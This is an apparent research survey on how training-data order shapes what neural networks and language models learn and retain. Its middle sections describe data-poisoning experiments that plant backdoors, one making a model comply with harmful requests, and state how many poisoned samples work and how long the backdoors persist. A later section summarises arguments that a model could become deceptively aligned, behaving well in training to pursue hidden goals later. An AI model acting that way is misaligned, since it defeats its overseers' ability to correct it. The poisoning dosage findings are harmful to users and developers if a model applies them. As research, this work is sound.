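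Curricula for preference training bear even more directly on a model's values. In direct preference optimisation, a model trains on pairs of replies to the same request, and each update makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. *What Do LLMs Learn First?* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes requests that are hard to understand from pairs of replies that are hard to tell apart. Models learned to handle complex requests early in training and learned to choose between similar replies more gradually.

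Li, Wang and Zhao then built a curriculum that paces the two kinds of difficulty separately. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, a model trained with this curriculum won 42.3% of comparisons after a correction for length, 2.1 points more than with other curricula. With 75% of the samples, the curriculum also matched ordinary training on the full dataset. These results measure quality and efficiency, and don't show whether training on the same preference data in a different order would change what a model prefers. Experiments that move safety data to a different point in training bear on that question more directly.

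### How much two shuffles differ

Every claim about a curriculum's effect needs a comparison with several shuffled runs, because different shuffles also produce different models. The experimenter should also separate the effect of order from that of the starting weights, which is possible if every order is run with every set of starting weights. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues did this while fine-tuning BERT on several small language tasks, varying the data order and the starting weights of the new output layer. Averaging the scores for each order over all the starting weights isolates the effect of order, and averaging the scores for each set of weights over all the orders isolates the effect of the weights. Order and starting weights contributed about equally to the variation in scores.

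The differences in average accuracy tend to be smaller when there is more data, as in the mostly similar pretraining runs in PolyPythias. Behaviour on unusual inputs can vary far more, as it did in the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues and the speech models in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, though order may not explain all of that variation. A curriculum could therefore change behaviour on unusual inputs without changing average accuracy, but one curriculum run and one shuffled run could also differ on those inputs by chance.

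Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, used an unusually thorough set of shuffled runs. They trained models with 65 million parameters on ten million sentences from Italian Wikipedia for three epochs. Some were encoders like BERT, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and others were decoders like GPT-2, which predict the next token. For each type, they trained 30 models on five shuffles and the reverse of each, with three sets of starting weights per order. They also sorted the sentences by length or by one of two readability scores, in both directions, and trained three models on each of these six orders.

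The experiment also showed two ways a curriculum can make learning look faster than it is. Sorting by length cut an encoder's training time from 7 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 18 minutes, but only because batches of sentences with similar lengths need less padding. Models that started with the longest sentences also picked up many linguistic features earlier. But by the tenth checkpoint, encoders trained in this order had processed 60 million tokens, compared with 8.7 million for those that started with the shortest sentences. For some features, the early lead disappeared when Dini and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of tokens.

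The final models were compared by ranking test sentences by how hard they were for each model to predict. Different random training orders led to very similar rankings. Decoders trained from easy to hard examples also agreed closely with those trained on shuffled data, with rank correlations above 0.93. Some hard-to-easy orders changed the decoders' rankings more, and encoders were sensitive to most of the orders.

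No curriculum improved linguistic skill in general, but some changed how well models represented particular properties of a sentence. Dini and colleagues tested how well a simple program could recover 60 such properties, including sentence length, from a model's internal representations. Late in training, the properties on which the curriculum runs differed noticeably from the shuffled runs were mostly the ones the researchers had used to sort the data. For instance, models trained in order of a readability score based on word and sentence length represented word length better than the other models did, by about 0.1 in rank correlation.

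The effect appeared in both encoders and decoders, whether training started with easy or hard text. The sorting rule affected what the models represented internally, as the stride did in LeDoux's arithmetic networks. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Dini and colleagues left about 4% of the sentences out of the readability curriculum for lack of a valid score. But sorting by length, which used every sentence, also improved how well the models represented length.

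## How much more does late training count than early training?

Late training usually counts for more than early training. How much more depends mainly on how high the learning rate is when the model trains on the data and on whether the later data conflicts with the earlier data. Early training can also leave differences that ordinary tests don't detect and that appear only when someone trains the model further.

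### Catastrophic forgetting and the recency effect

When a neural network trains on something new, it can abruptly lose something it learned earlier. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in the late 1980s. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), it happens because training on a second task changes weights that were important for the first. This is why Kwapong's digit networks forgot much more when both tasks shared the same outputs.

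The recency effect is the more general tendency of later training data to influence the final model more strongly than earlier data. Any update can partly overwrite the ones before it, even when they all train the same task. In the earlier example with one weight, every update keeps nine tenths of the current weight. The final weight is therefore an average of the values that the batches pull towards, in which the last update counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, and so on. The last ten updates together count for 65%, and the last fifty for 99.5%.

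In a large model, the last data doesn't always override earlier data. The model has billions of weights, so new training may leave most of what it has learned unchanged, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

### Forgetting in real training pipelines

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 post-trained models with the versions they started from. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, because average accuracy can hide these losses when the model improves on other questions. They also subtracted the losses that guessing alone would produce. On a four-option test, for example, a model with 80% accuracy probably got about 7% of the questions right by guessing, and it will get some of those wrong the next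 time even if it has forgotten nothing.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. After instruction tuning, the models forgot the most on questions about culture and general knowledge. Harmon and colleagues note that this is far less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. Some of the apparent forgetting may reflect answers that were hard to extract rather than lost knowledge. For example, a model with extra training on code might answer a question about a president and then carry on writing code.

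Behaviour may be less durable than knowledge. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 80 billion parameters and found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviours after post-training. No remedy worked for all of them. Later fine-tuning can also override motives a model acquired in midtraining.

These studies measure how much the later stages displace the earlier ones, but they don't isolate the effect of order, because nobody trained the same models with the stages reversed.

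### Scoring past batches with the final model

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness measure how well a model retains each part of its training data. After training, they freeze the weights and calculate the loss on every past batch, in the order in which the model received them. The results form the training re-evaluation curve:

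L_re(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

Here Bₜ is the batch from step t, θ_T is the vector of final weights, and L is the loss. The batches are random samples from the same mixture of text, so any systematic rise or fall in the curve comes from the batches' position in training. If the model retained every batch equally well, the curve would be flat. A completely forgotten batch has about the same loss as text the model was never trained on.

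A model can end up fitting the last batches of its training data less well than some much older ones. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters whose learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The final model's loss was lowest on the batches seen just before the drop and higher on those seen afterwards. The ordinary training curve gives the opposite impression, because loss on new text falls quickly after the drop.

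A model can retain its training text without getting better at new text, so Bergsma and colleagues also tested where in training useful data should go. They trained ten models on the same 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in code. Each model received the code-rich text in a different tenth of training, with no data repeated, so the runs differed only in order. The model that received this text where the curve was lowest, before the drop in learning rate, was best at predicting new code. The best tenth was also where the curve was lowest under two schedules that lowered the learning rate gradually.

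### Why the best-retained batches need not be the last

The explanation lies in AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight slightly and then adds a new update. If ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and λ is the strength of the decay, the shrinking multiplies each weight by 1 − ηₜλ. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all the updates, in which update i has the share

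cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

The first factor reflects the size of the update when it happened, and the others reflect how much of it remains after later steps. A late update has had few steps to shrink it, but it was small to begin with if the learning rate was already low.

Suppose ηλ is 0.001 for 7,000 steps and then falls to a hundredth of that for the last 3,000. The table compares the shares of five updates.

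| Update | Share relative to the last update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3,500 | 2.9 |
| 6,000 | 36 |
| 7,000 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

The update just before the drop counts about 97 times as much as the last one. Even an update from the first half of training counts nearly three times as much. The last 3,000 updates together account for about 3% of the total.

Bergsma and colleagues summarise how quickly shares fade with a single number, the timescale:

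τ = B / (ηλD)

The timescale is B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size and D the length of training, both in tokens, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. It is roughly the fraction of training over which the final weights average the updates. With 10,000 steps and a constant ηλ of 0.001, the timescale is 0.1, so an update's share of the weights falls by about 63% over the next tenth of training. Changing the batch size, the learning rate or the weight decay had nearly the same effect on the curve if it changed the timescale by the same amount. Adam's momentum settings made little difference.

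The shares alone overstate the influence of early batches. An early update lowers the loss on its batch at the weights the model has then, and the same change may help less once the other weights have moved. Bergsma and colleagues therefore add a term for how far training has progressed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predicted curve is

1 − √c × t^m

where c is a batch's share and t is the fraction of training completed when the batch arrives. The exponent m depends on the timescale and on the number of training tokens per parameter. With 20 tokens per parameter and a timescale of 0.3, it is about 4, which reduces the term for a batch halfway through training to about 0.07 of its value at the end. They fitted the formula for m to models with 111 million parameters. For models up to 30 times larger, the correlation between predicted and actual curves was about 0.98, so a developer can estimate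 the curve before training starts.

The calculation also accounts for a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Ending training on school mathematics problems helped the 8-billion-parameter model on similar problems, but not the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, while the learning rate was falling to zero. The problems could therefore hardly change its weights, even though they came last.

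Late data still has an advantage over very early data under all of these schedules. The best position was often late in training, but before the learning rate became too small. The gains from finding that position can be modest. When Bergsma and colleagues continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model, mathematical text helped more in the middle of the extra training than at the end at all three learning rates they tried, but the differences in loss were tiny.

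### When poisoned data has the most effect

The re-evaluation curve measures how well a model predicts text, which may not match how long it keeps a behaviour. Experiments with poisoned data, meaning examples that an attacker has altered, test how long a behaviour lasts more directly. A backdoor is easy to measure because the behaviour either appears after the trigger or does not. Poisoning changes the data, but an experimenter can then test the effect of order alone by moving the same poisoned examples to different points in training.

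In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot, on poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They mixed the poisoned examples with an equal number of ordinary refusals and placed them either at random positions, all at the beginning, or all at the end. The rest of the data was harmless requests and replies.

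| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled throughout | Most effective | Most effective |
| All last | Effective with about 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |
| All first | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

The bottom row shows a recency effect, because later harmless training mostly removed the backdoor, which almost never worked after 100,000 harmless examples. But poison at the end of training did no better than shuffled poison. It also failed when the learning rate fell towards zero, as one would expect from the shares in AdamW.

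One result contradicts the rule that later training counts more, even at a constant learning rate. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues infer that harmless fine-tuning made the model harder to poison without fully erasing a backdoor it already had. This is supported by their finding that fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when less harmless training came before them. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of training, but they have no good explanation for why harmless training would have this effect.

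More prior training did not always make a model harder to poison. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues took three versions of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. They trained each version on poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, after about four batches.

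They also compared clustered and spread-out poison by varying how many poisoned examples each batch contained and how often such batches appeared. The total number of poisoned examples mattered most. Packing more of them into each batch made each one somewhat less effective, possibly because the model then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data. An attacker would gain little from clustering the poison.

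How the poison was distributed also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Three differently mixed versions worked almost every time right after poisoning but faded at different rates during later clean training. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues consider three cases too few to explain the pattern. In a separate test, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. If that trend holds, going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers the success rate only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

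Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate of a language-switching backdoor to below 30%. The comparison with the Llama experiment, which used 100,000 harmless examples, is rough because the model and backdoor were different, but it suggests that the content of late training can matter more than its length.

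Poison introduced early can also survive a full set of later training stages. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor created by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and that the effect was stronger in larger models.

### Recovery before the data returns

Forgetting doesn't always increase with the time since a model last trained on something. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles in a fixed order. They trained it on each article for ten consecutive updates before moving to the next, and went through the sequence five times.

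During the second pass, the loss on article 1 rose as expected while the model trained on other articles. It peaked around article 60 and then began to fall. Before the model trained on article 1 again, it had already recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. They saw the same pattern for the other articles, but not when they shuffled the order of the articles in each pass.

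The articles were unrelated and never appeared together in the model's input, so the model couldn't have learned their order by reading one after another. Training on an article also lowered the loss on its neighbours in the sequence, almost as much for the one before it as for the one after it. Neighbours seem to have become linked inside the model because their updates kept occurring close together.

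Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model with fast and slow weights. The fast weights jump to the best values for the current article. The slow weights then shift a little, which brings the best values for neighbouring articles closer together. After many passes, these values form a circle in the order of the sequence. As training moves around the circle, the fast weights get closer to the best values for article 1 before the model sees that article again. In the Pythia model, the output weights also traced a spiral with one turn per pass.

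The recovery made the model better at predicting whichever article came next. Over passes two to five, its average loss on the next article was 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. This measure is useful for a system that encounters the same situations in a regular cycle, but it doesn't capture performance on new articles.

Larger models recovered more, while the smallest, with 160 million parameters, recovered much less. With only one update per article, recovery was slight and required a higher learning rate. Ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce the effect because it does not repeat a fixed sequence many times or take several updates in a row on each document.

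### Traces of training order

A model can contain traces of training order even without a repeated cycle. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, for five epochs each. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with random names in place of the real ones so that the model could not use what it already knew about these people. Each person appeared in only one dataset, and the datasets were otherwise similar.

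After the last stage, the researchers asked the model about each name and recorded its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from the activations. A probe distinguished names in the first dataset from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It also worked on names left out of its training, so it had not merely memorised which names came first. When the researchers averaged the activations for each dataset, the six averages lay roughly along a line in the order of training.

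This trace partly reflects recency. Training the model on an old dataset again moved that dataset's average to the most recent end of the line. More training on a dataset also moved its average in that direction, so a dataset's position does not depend only on when the model trained on it. Differences in the model's confidence and in the overall size of its activations explained only a small part of the effect.

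Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six datasets mixed together. Every dataset was now equally recent, but the best probe could still distinguish the first from the last with about 63% accuracy. For a version with more natural names and sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. The researchers suggest that nothing in gradient descent pushes the model to remove a difference that doesn't interfere with the task. When they mixed the datasets from the start, the probes did no better than chance, so the difference the probes detected came from the original order.

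At 63% accuracy, the trace is weak evidence about any one name, though it is clear across thousands of them. The trace of individual training examples was weaker still. When every person appeared in both training stages but with different questions in each, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time. This signal disappeared after mixed training.

The probes show that information about order is present in the activations, but not that it affects the model's answers. After extra fine-tuning on the task, a model could name the stage in which it had learned about a person, with 79.8% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use this information without such training. Their experiments used small models and artificial facts, and did not study preferences. Such traces might help someone check how a developer trained a model, but two models with different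 traces could still behave identically.

### Differences that appear only under later training

The order of training examples can also change how a model responds to more training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) showed this with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining from scratch. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on that data. Many practical methods use only the data to be forgotten, regardless of when the model learned it.

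Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each model was trained in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the order listed. Every ordering used the same examples the same number of times. The learning-rate schedule and the optimiser restarted at every stage, so updates in the last stage were not smaller merely because it came last.

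All versions then went through the same procedure to unlearn the refusals. One method was gradient ascent, which does the opposite of ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the chosen replies less likely. The table shows how much it reduced the average log probability of a refusal, so a higher number means faster forgetting. The two largest models had a lower learning rate during unlearning, so only numbers in the same column can be compared fairly.

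| Position of refusal training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

All five models forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals became more likely. Yu and colleagues also tried two refinements of gradient ascent and report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method. Their figures show a second exception, in the largest Qwen model with one of the refinements. The first three positions had no consistent ranking.

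This recency effect may arise partly because a model that has just trained on refusals gives them a high probability, and gradient ascent makes slow progress at first when a reply's probability is close to 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama models that started with nearly identical predictions and still diverged during unlearning.

The side effects also depended on order. After gradient ascent, the largest Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics ranged from 6 percentage points higher to 23 points lower than before. Most of these results come from one run per order, so individual figures could partly reflect chance. Four repeats with the smaller Qwen model gave consistent results for the first few steps, but the results diverged as unlearning continued.

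Yu and colleagues also proved a theorem about linear regression that shows why small differences can grow. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, with a penalty in each stage for moving far from the previous weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent. After enough steps t, the average squared difference between their predictions on m test points is at least

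(σ²‖PΔ‖² / 4m) × (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

Δ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, and PΔ is the part of it that affects predictions on the examples to be forgotten. σ measures how strongly such differences affect predictions on the test points. The growth rate ρ increases with the learning rate. Because ρ is positive, the bound grows exponentially, and the two models cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

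In the one-weight example, training on A and B in the two orders produced weights 0.02 apart, and further ordinary training would shrink that gap by a tenth at each step. Gradient ascent moves both weights away from the minimum, so the gap instead grows by a tenth at each step and reaches about 2.3 after 50 steps.

Gradient ascent would amplify a gap from any source, including a different random shuffle, so the theorem is as much about the instability of gradient ascent as about order. The consistent recency effect in the language models is better evidence that order itself matters, because random variation would not keep making the last stage the slowest to unlearn.

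A smaller experiment tested whether order affects what a model forgets as well as how fast. Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful replies. They tried all six orders of the three kinds of reply, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the harmful wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both harmful wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the unlearned wording became unlikely, so the model could still give the same harmful answer in other words. Testing only the unlearned wording would not have revealed this difference. The experiment used one model and only 40 requests, so the result may not be a general rule.

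## Could early training fix a model's values for good?

Nobody has shown that early training can permanently fix a model's values. But small networks do commit early to one of several possible solutions, and some AI safety researchers suspect that larger models could commit to a set of values in the same way. Their argument needs three claims:

1. Several sets of values fit the training data equally well.
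2. What a model learns first affects which of these sets it ends up with.
3. Later training does not undo the choice.

If all three are true, two models could train on the same examples in different orders, behave alike on all of them, and still have different lasting preferences. A small change to the one-weight example shows that either early or late training can have the larger effect, although late training usually does because of the recency effect.

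### When the first block wins

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is ¼(w² − 1)² − cw on batch A and ¼(w² − 1)² + cw on batch B. The last term pushes w up on A and down on B, with strength c. The average of the two losses has two perfect solutions, w = 1 and w = −1, where it is zero, with a hump between them. Training starts at the top of the hump, w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1.

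| Order of the 100 updates | Final w, weak pull (c = 0.2) | Final w, strong pull (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty A, then fifty B | +0.88 | −1.32 |
| Fifty B, then fifty A | −0.88 | +1.32 |

With the strong pull, the last block determines where the weight ends up, as in the original example. With the weak pull, the first block does, because it moves the weight into one of the two valleys and the second block is too weak to push it back over the hump. If training then alternates between A and B, the weight settles near the solution in that valley and stays there. The switch between these outcomes happens at a pull of about 0.38, provided the blocks are long enough.

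### High and low path dependence

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a range from high path dependence, where training runs that differ only slightly can produce very different models, to low path dependence, where similar runs all reach essentially the same solution, whatever happened early on. Hubinger leans slightly towards the low end.

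Suppose a model can learn early either to detect what users want to hear or to keep track of facts. Either skill would let it answer questions where the honest answer is also the one users want. Under high path dependence, the model answers these questions with whichever skill it learns first. The loss then falls, leaving little gradient to build the other skill.

Low path dependence could arise in two ways. The model might eventually learn both skills and combine them in the same way regardless of which came first. Or models might differ for most of training until a more general ability appears and replaces both early solutions. In that case, a developer who found a model honest halfway through training could not count on it staying honest. High path dependence would make such early checks more reliable.

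### Two arguments about deceptive alignment

Hubinger is mainly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. He gives separate arguments for how it could arise under high and low path dependence.

The argument for high path dependence starts with a model that has learned rough goals, or proxies. For example, in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, an agent may learn to go right rather than to get the coin. The model also learns about the world, and eventually learns that it is in training. If its proxies come to match the intended goal exactly before that point, deception would not improve its performance, so training would not favor it.

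Hubinger considers this sequence unlikely when the intended goal is complex, because learning about the world lowers the loss more than refining a proxy that already works fairly well. The model would then know more about what its developers want than its proxies reflect. Training could close this gap by making the model aim at whatever the developers want, but specifying that aim exactly would take many corrections. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model with the long-term goal of collecting coins, for example, has a reason to do whatever training rewards for now. Any other long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour, so training would no longer correct the goal, and the accidental early proxies would remain.

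If path dependence is low, the result depends on which kinds of solution training generally favours. Hubinger considers preferences for simple solutions and for fast ones. A preference for simplicity favours deceptive models, because a goal such as "collect coins for ever" takes less information to specify than everything a developer wants. A preference for speed works against them, because a deceptive model has to spend time working out what training rewards.

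Under low path dependence, a model could still become deceptively aligned, but reordering the data could neither cause nor prevent it. Under high path dependence, a developer might reduce the risk by teaching the intended goals before the model learns much about its own training. Both arguments concern hypothetical models and assume training so demanding that only a model that fully understands its developers' aims can do well.

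### Shard theory

Shard theory describes another way early training could shape later values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it to explain human values, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They describe these values as influences on decisions, called shards, that form through reward and become active in particular situations. When someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, for instance, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to meet the friend.

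Turner applies the idea to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which imagines training a robot to value diamonds. The robot already has a concept of a diamond from earlier training, and it receives reward for approaching one. Turner suggests three ways in which the resulting preference could become entrenched:

- The preference helps to earn later rewards, so training keeps strengthening it and leaves little gradient for rival motives.
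- It affects where the robot goes, and therefore which experiences it later trains on.
- Once the robot understands its own training, it avoids experiences that would weaken the preference, because these would lead to fewer diamonds.

Only the first of these could occur in pretraining on a fixed dataset. The second requires reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour generates its training data. Two robots given early tasks in different orders would then collect different data, so the difference between them would no longer come from order alone. The third requires a model capable enough to predict and influence its own updates.

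Turner presents this as a plausible story with invented details, and leaves open whether shard theory applies to AI at all. One objection is that the same rewards might teach the robot to like glittering stones or being near diamonds, and nobody knows which of these values would survive once the robot began to reflect on its own motives. In Turner's story, the trainers address part of this problem by sometimes replacing the diamond with another object and penalising the robot for approaching it. This amounts to adding data that is consistent with fewer sets of values.

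### Do equally good solutions behave differently?

Hubinger cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. Two findings suggest that it is high. The BERT models of McCoy and colleagues had nearly equal test scores but used different rules on unusual sentences, and reinforcement learning often succeeds in one run and fails in another with the same settings.

In grokking, by contrast, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Hubinger argues that such networks end up with the exact algorithm regardless of what they did earlier. But when LeDoux's arithmetic networks succeeded, they gave the same answers using frequencies that depended on the order of the data.

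Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. The two methods were about equally likely to produce a given solution, which suggests that the route gradient descent takes matters little.

### When a network commits to a solution

Experimenters can measure when a network settles into one region of low loss. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for a number of steps, then made two copies of each. They finished training the copies with different random data orders and random changes to the images. They blended the two sets of final weights in various proportions and measured the error of each blend.

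If the error stays nearly flat from one copy to the other, both lie in the same low-loss region and are "linearly mode connected". If the error rises, a barrier separates them. In the two-valley example, an equal blend of w = 1 and w = −1 is w = 0, which is the top of the hump.

When the copies separated at the very start of training, a barrier appeared for every network except the smallest, and the worst blends did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared if the copies shared the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 or 20% for ResNet-50. Frankle and colleagues gave copies of two of the networks a full-length training run after the split and got the same result, so the barrier did not disappear simply because the copies had less time to drift apart.

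So for these networks, the data order early in training helps select a region, and later shuffles do not move the network out of it. But every later order was random, so the experiment does not rule out that a long, one-sided block of examples could move it out.

Networks in separate regions can also behave identically. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the outputs. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires either that the two networks share the early part of training or that their units be rearranged to match.

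Experiments on language models give some evidence that models in different regions can behave differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights fell into a small set of regions. On inference, paraphrase and grammar tasks, models in the same region tended to generalise to unfamiliar data in the same way. The researchers searched for a rearrangement of units that would merge the regions and found none. A difference in how models generalise is closer to a difference in values than a loss barrier is, though here it still concerns linguistic rules.

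Later work suggests that small changes early in training can easily alter which region a network ends up in, but that it is hard to control which region that will be. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, but slightly altered one copy's weights at the point where the two split. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different regions. Changes made later quickly became less likely to do so.

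If almost any disturbance can change the outcome, a particular order of early examples may change it too, but not necessarily in a predictable direction. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks are far more stable than new ones. But more pretraining made some language models less stable during fine-tuning, so models do not always become harder to change as they train.

The curvature of the loss, as well as barriers in it, may keep a network in place. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the copying experiment with a larger image classifier and measured curvature along the low-loss paths connecting the copies. Differences in curvature along these paths became relatively more important late in training. The noise in gradient descent tends to push a network away from sharply curved areas, so these differences could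 keep two copies apart even where the loss between them barely changes.

### Critical learning periods

If early choices are permanent, bad early data should do damage that good later data cannot repair. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested this by training an image classifier on blurred photographs and then giving it 160 epochs of clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was much higher, up to three times that of a classifier trained without blur. They compared this to children with cataracts, whose sight may never fully recover if treatment comes too late.

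Blurring changes the data, but Achille and colleagues came closer to testing order in another experiment, where they kept the blurred period at 40 epochs and moved it to different points in training. The blurring did the most damage when it began around epoch 30 and little or none when it began much later.

The type of damage also mattered. Networks recovered fully from training on upside-down images or on consistently swapped labels. Pure noise harmed them less than blur did, probably because blurred images trained them to expect no fine detail. A model's preferences about how to act may be more like labels than like the detection of fine detail. If so, the lasting effect of blur is weak evidence that early values would last. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in much simpler networks and traced them mainly to the networks' depth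 and the structure of the data.

More recent work suggests that the damage is largely reversible. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced the blur result with a learning rate that fell by 3% every epoch, so after 60 blurred epochs, training on clear images began at about 16% of the original rate. Resetting the learning rate to its original value at the switch to clear images almost closed the gap in accuracy. When the early training had used only 1,000 clear images instead of blurred ones, the reset closed the gap completely.

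Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, so the falling rate cannot be the entire cause. But Pawlak's result shows that larger updates can overcome a deficit that has outlasted 160 epochs of good data. They might also change a value that seems permanent.

Pawlak also blurred only some classes of image. The mistakes were concentrated in those classes, which makes them harder to notice from overall accuracy. Resetting the learning rate helped less, so a narrow early influence may be harder to undo than a broad one.

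### The same example at different stages

Research on data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples, offers more direct evidence that timing matters. Standard methods give each example a single influence score for all of training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), Lee, Smith and colleagues argue that the score should change as a model develops, because networks learn in stages and an example that helps at one stage can do harm at another.

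Lee and colleagues trained a small network to learn the features of eight plants and animals. It first separated plants from animals, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. They removed the dog example for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training, and measured the effect on the network's loss for the cat. Removing the dog around epoch 3,000 raised the loss for the cat, while removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered that loss.

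This is probably because the dog first helps the network learn what dogs and cats have in common, but interferes once the network has to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues measured the loss only during the 100 epochs without the dog, so this experiment does not show whether the effect lasts.

Lee and colleagues tracked the consequences for longer in their language-model experiment. They studied induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text, induction heads help the model predict "B" after the next "A". The researchers trained copies of a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps, using the same starting weights and data order. In each copy, they counted the loss on repeated patterns four times as heavily during one period of 500 steps.

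Without this emphasis, induction heads appeared at around step 7,000. Emphasis starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them appear as early as step 5,000. Emphasis starting at step 2,000 made little difference. Emphasis near the beginning of training delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming.

These runs all gave extra weight to some data, so they differ from the normal run in more than order. They differ from each other mainly in the timing of that extra weight, which supports the claim that early learning affects later learning. The evidence that the effect is permanent is much weaker, because the model was tiny, each period had only one run, and a longer run might have produced the missing induction heads.

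### The case against strong order effects

Critics in AI safety forums doubt that training order has strong effects in general, because language models develop in such regular ways. In one experiment, researchers prompted a model with 12 billion parameters with the first 32 tokens of each training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The texts it had memorised were spread evenly from the beginning of training to the end. (A model with 110 million parameters did gradually forget planted sequences of random tokens, but these are less like ordinary text.) Induction heads also form at around the same point in training in models of many sizes, and different shuffles of the training data usually produce models with similar average accuracy.

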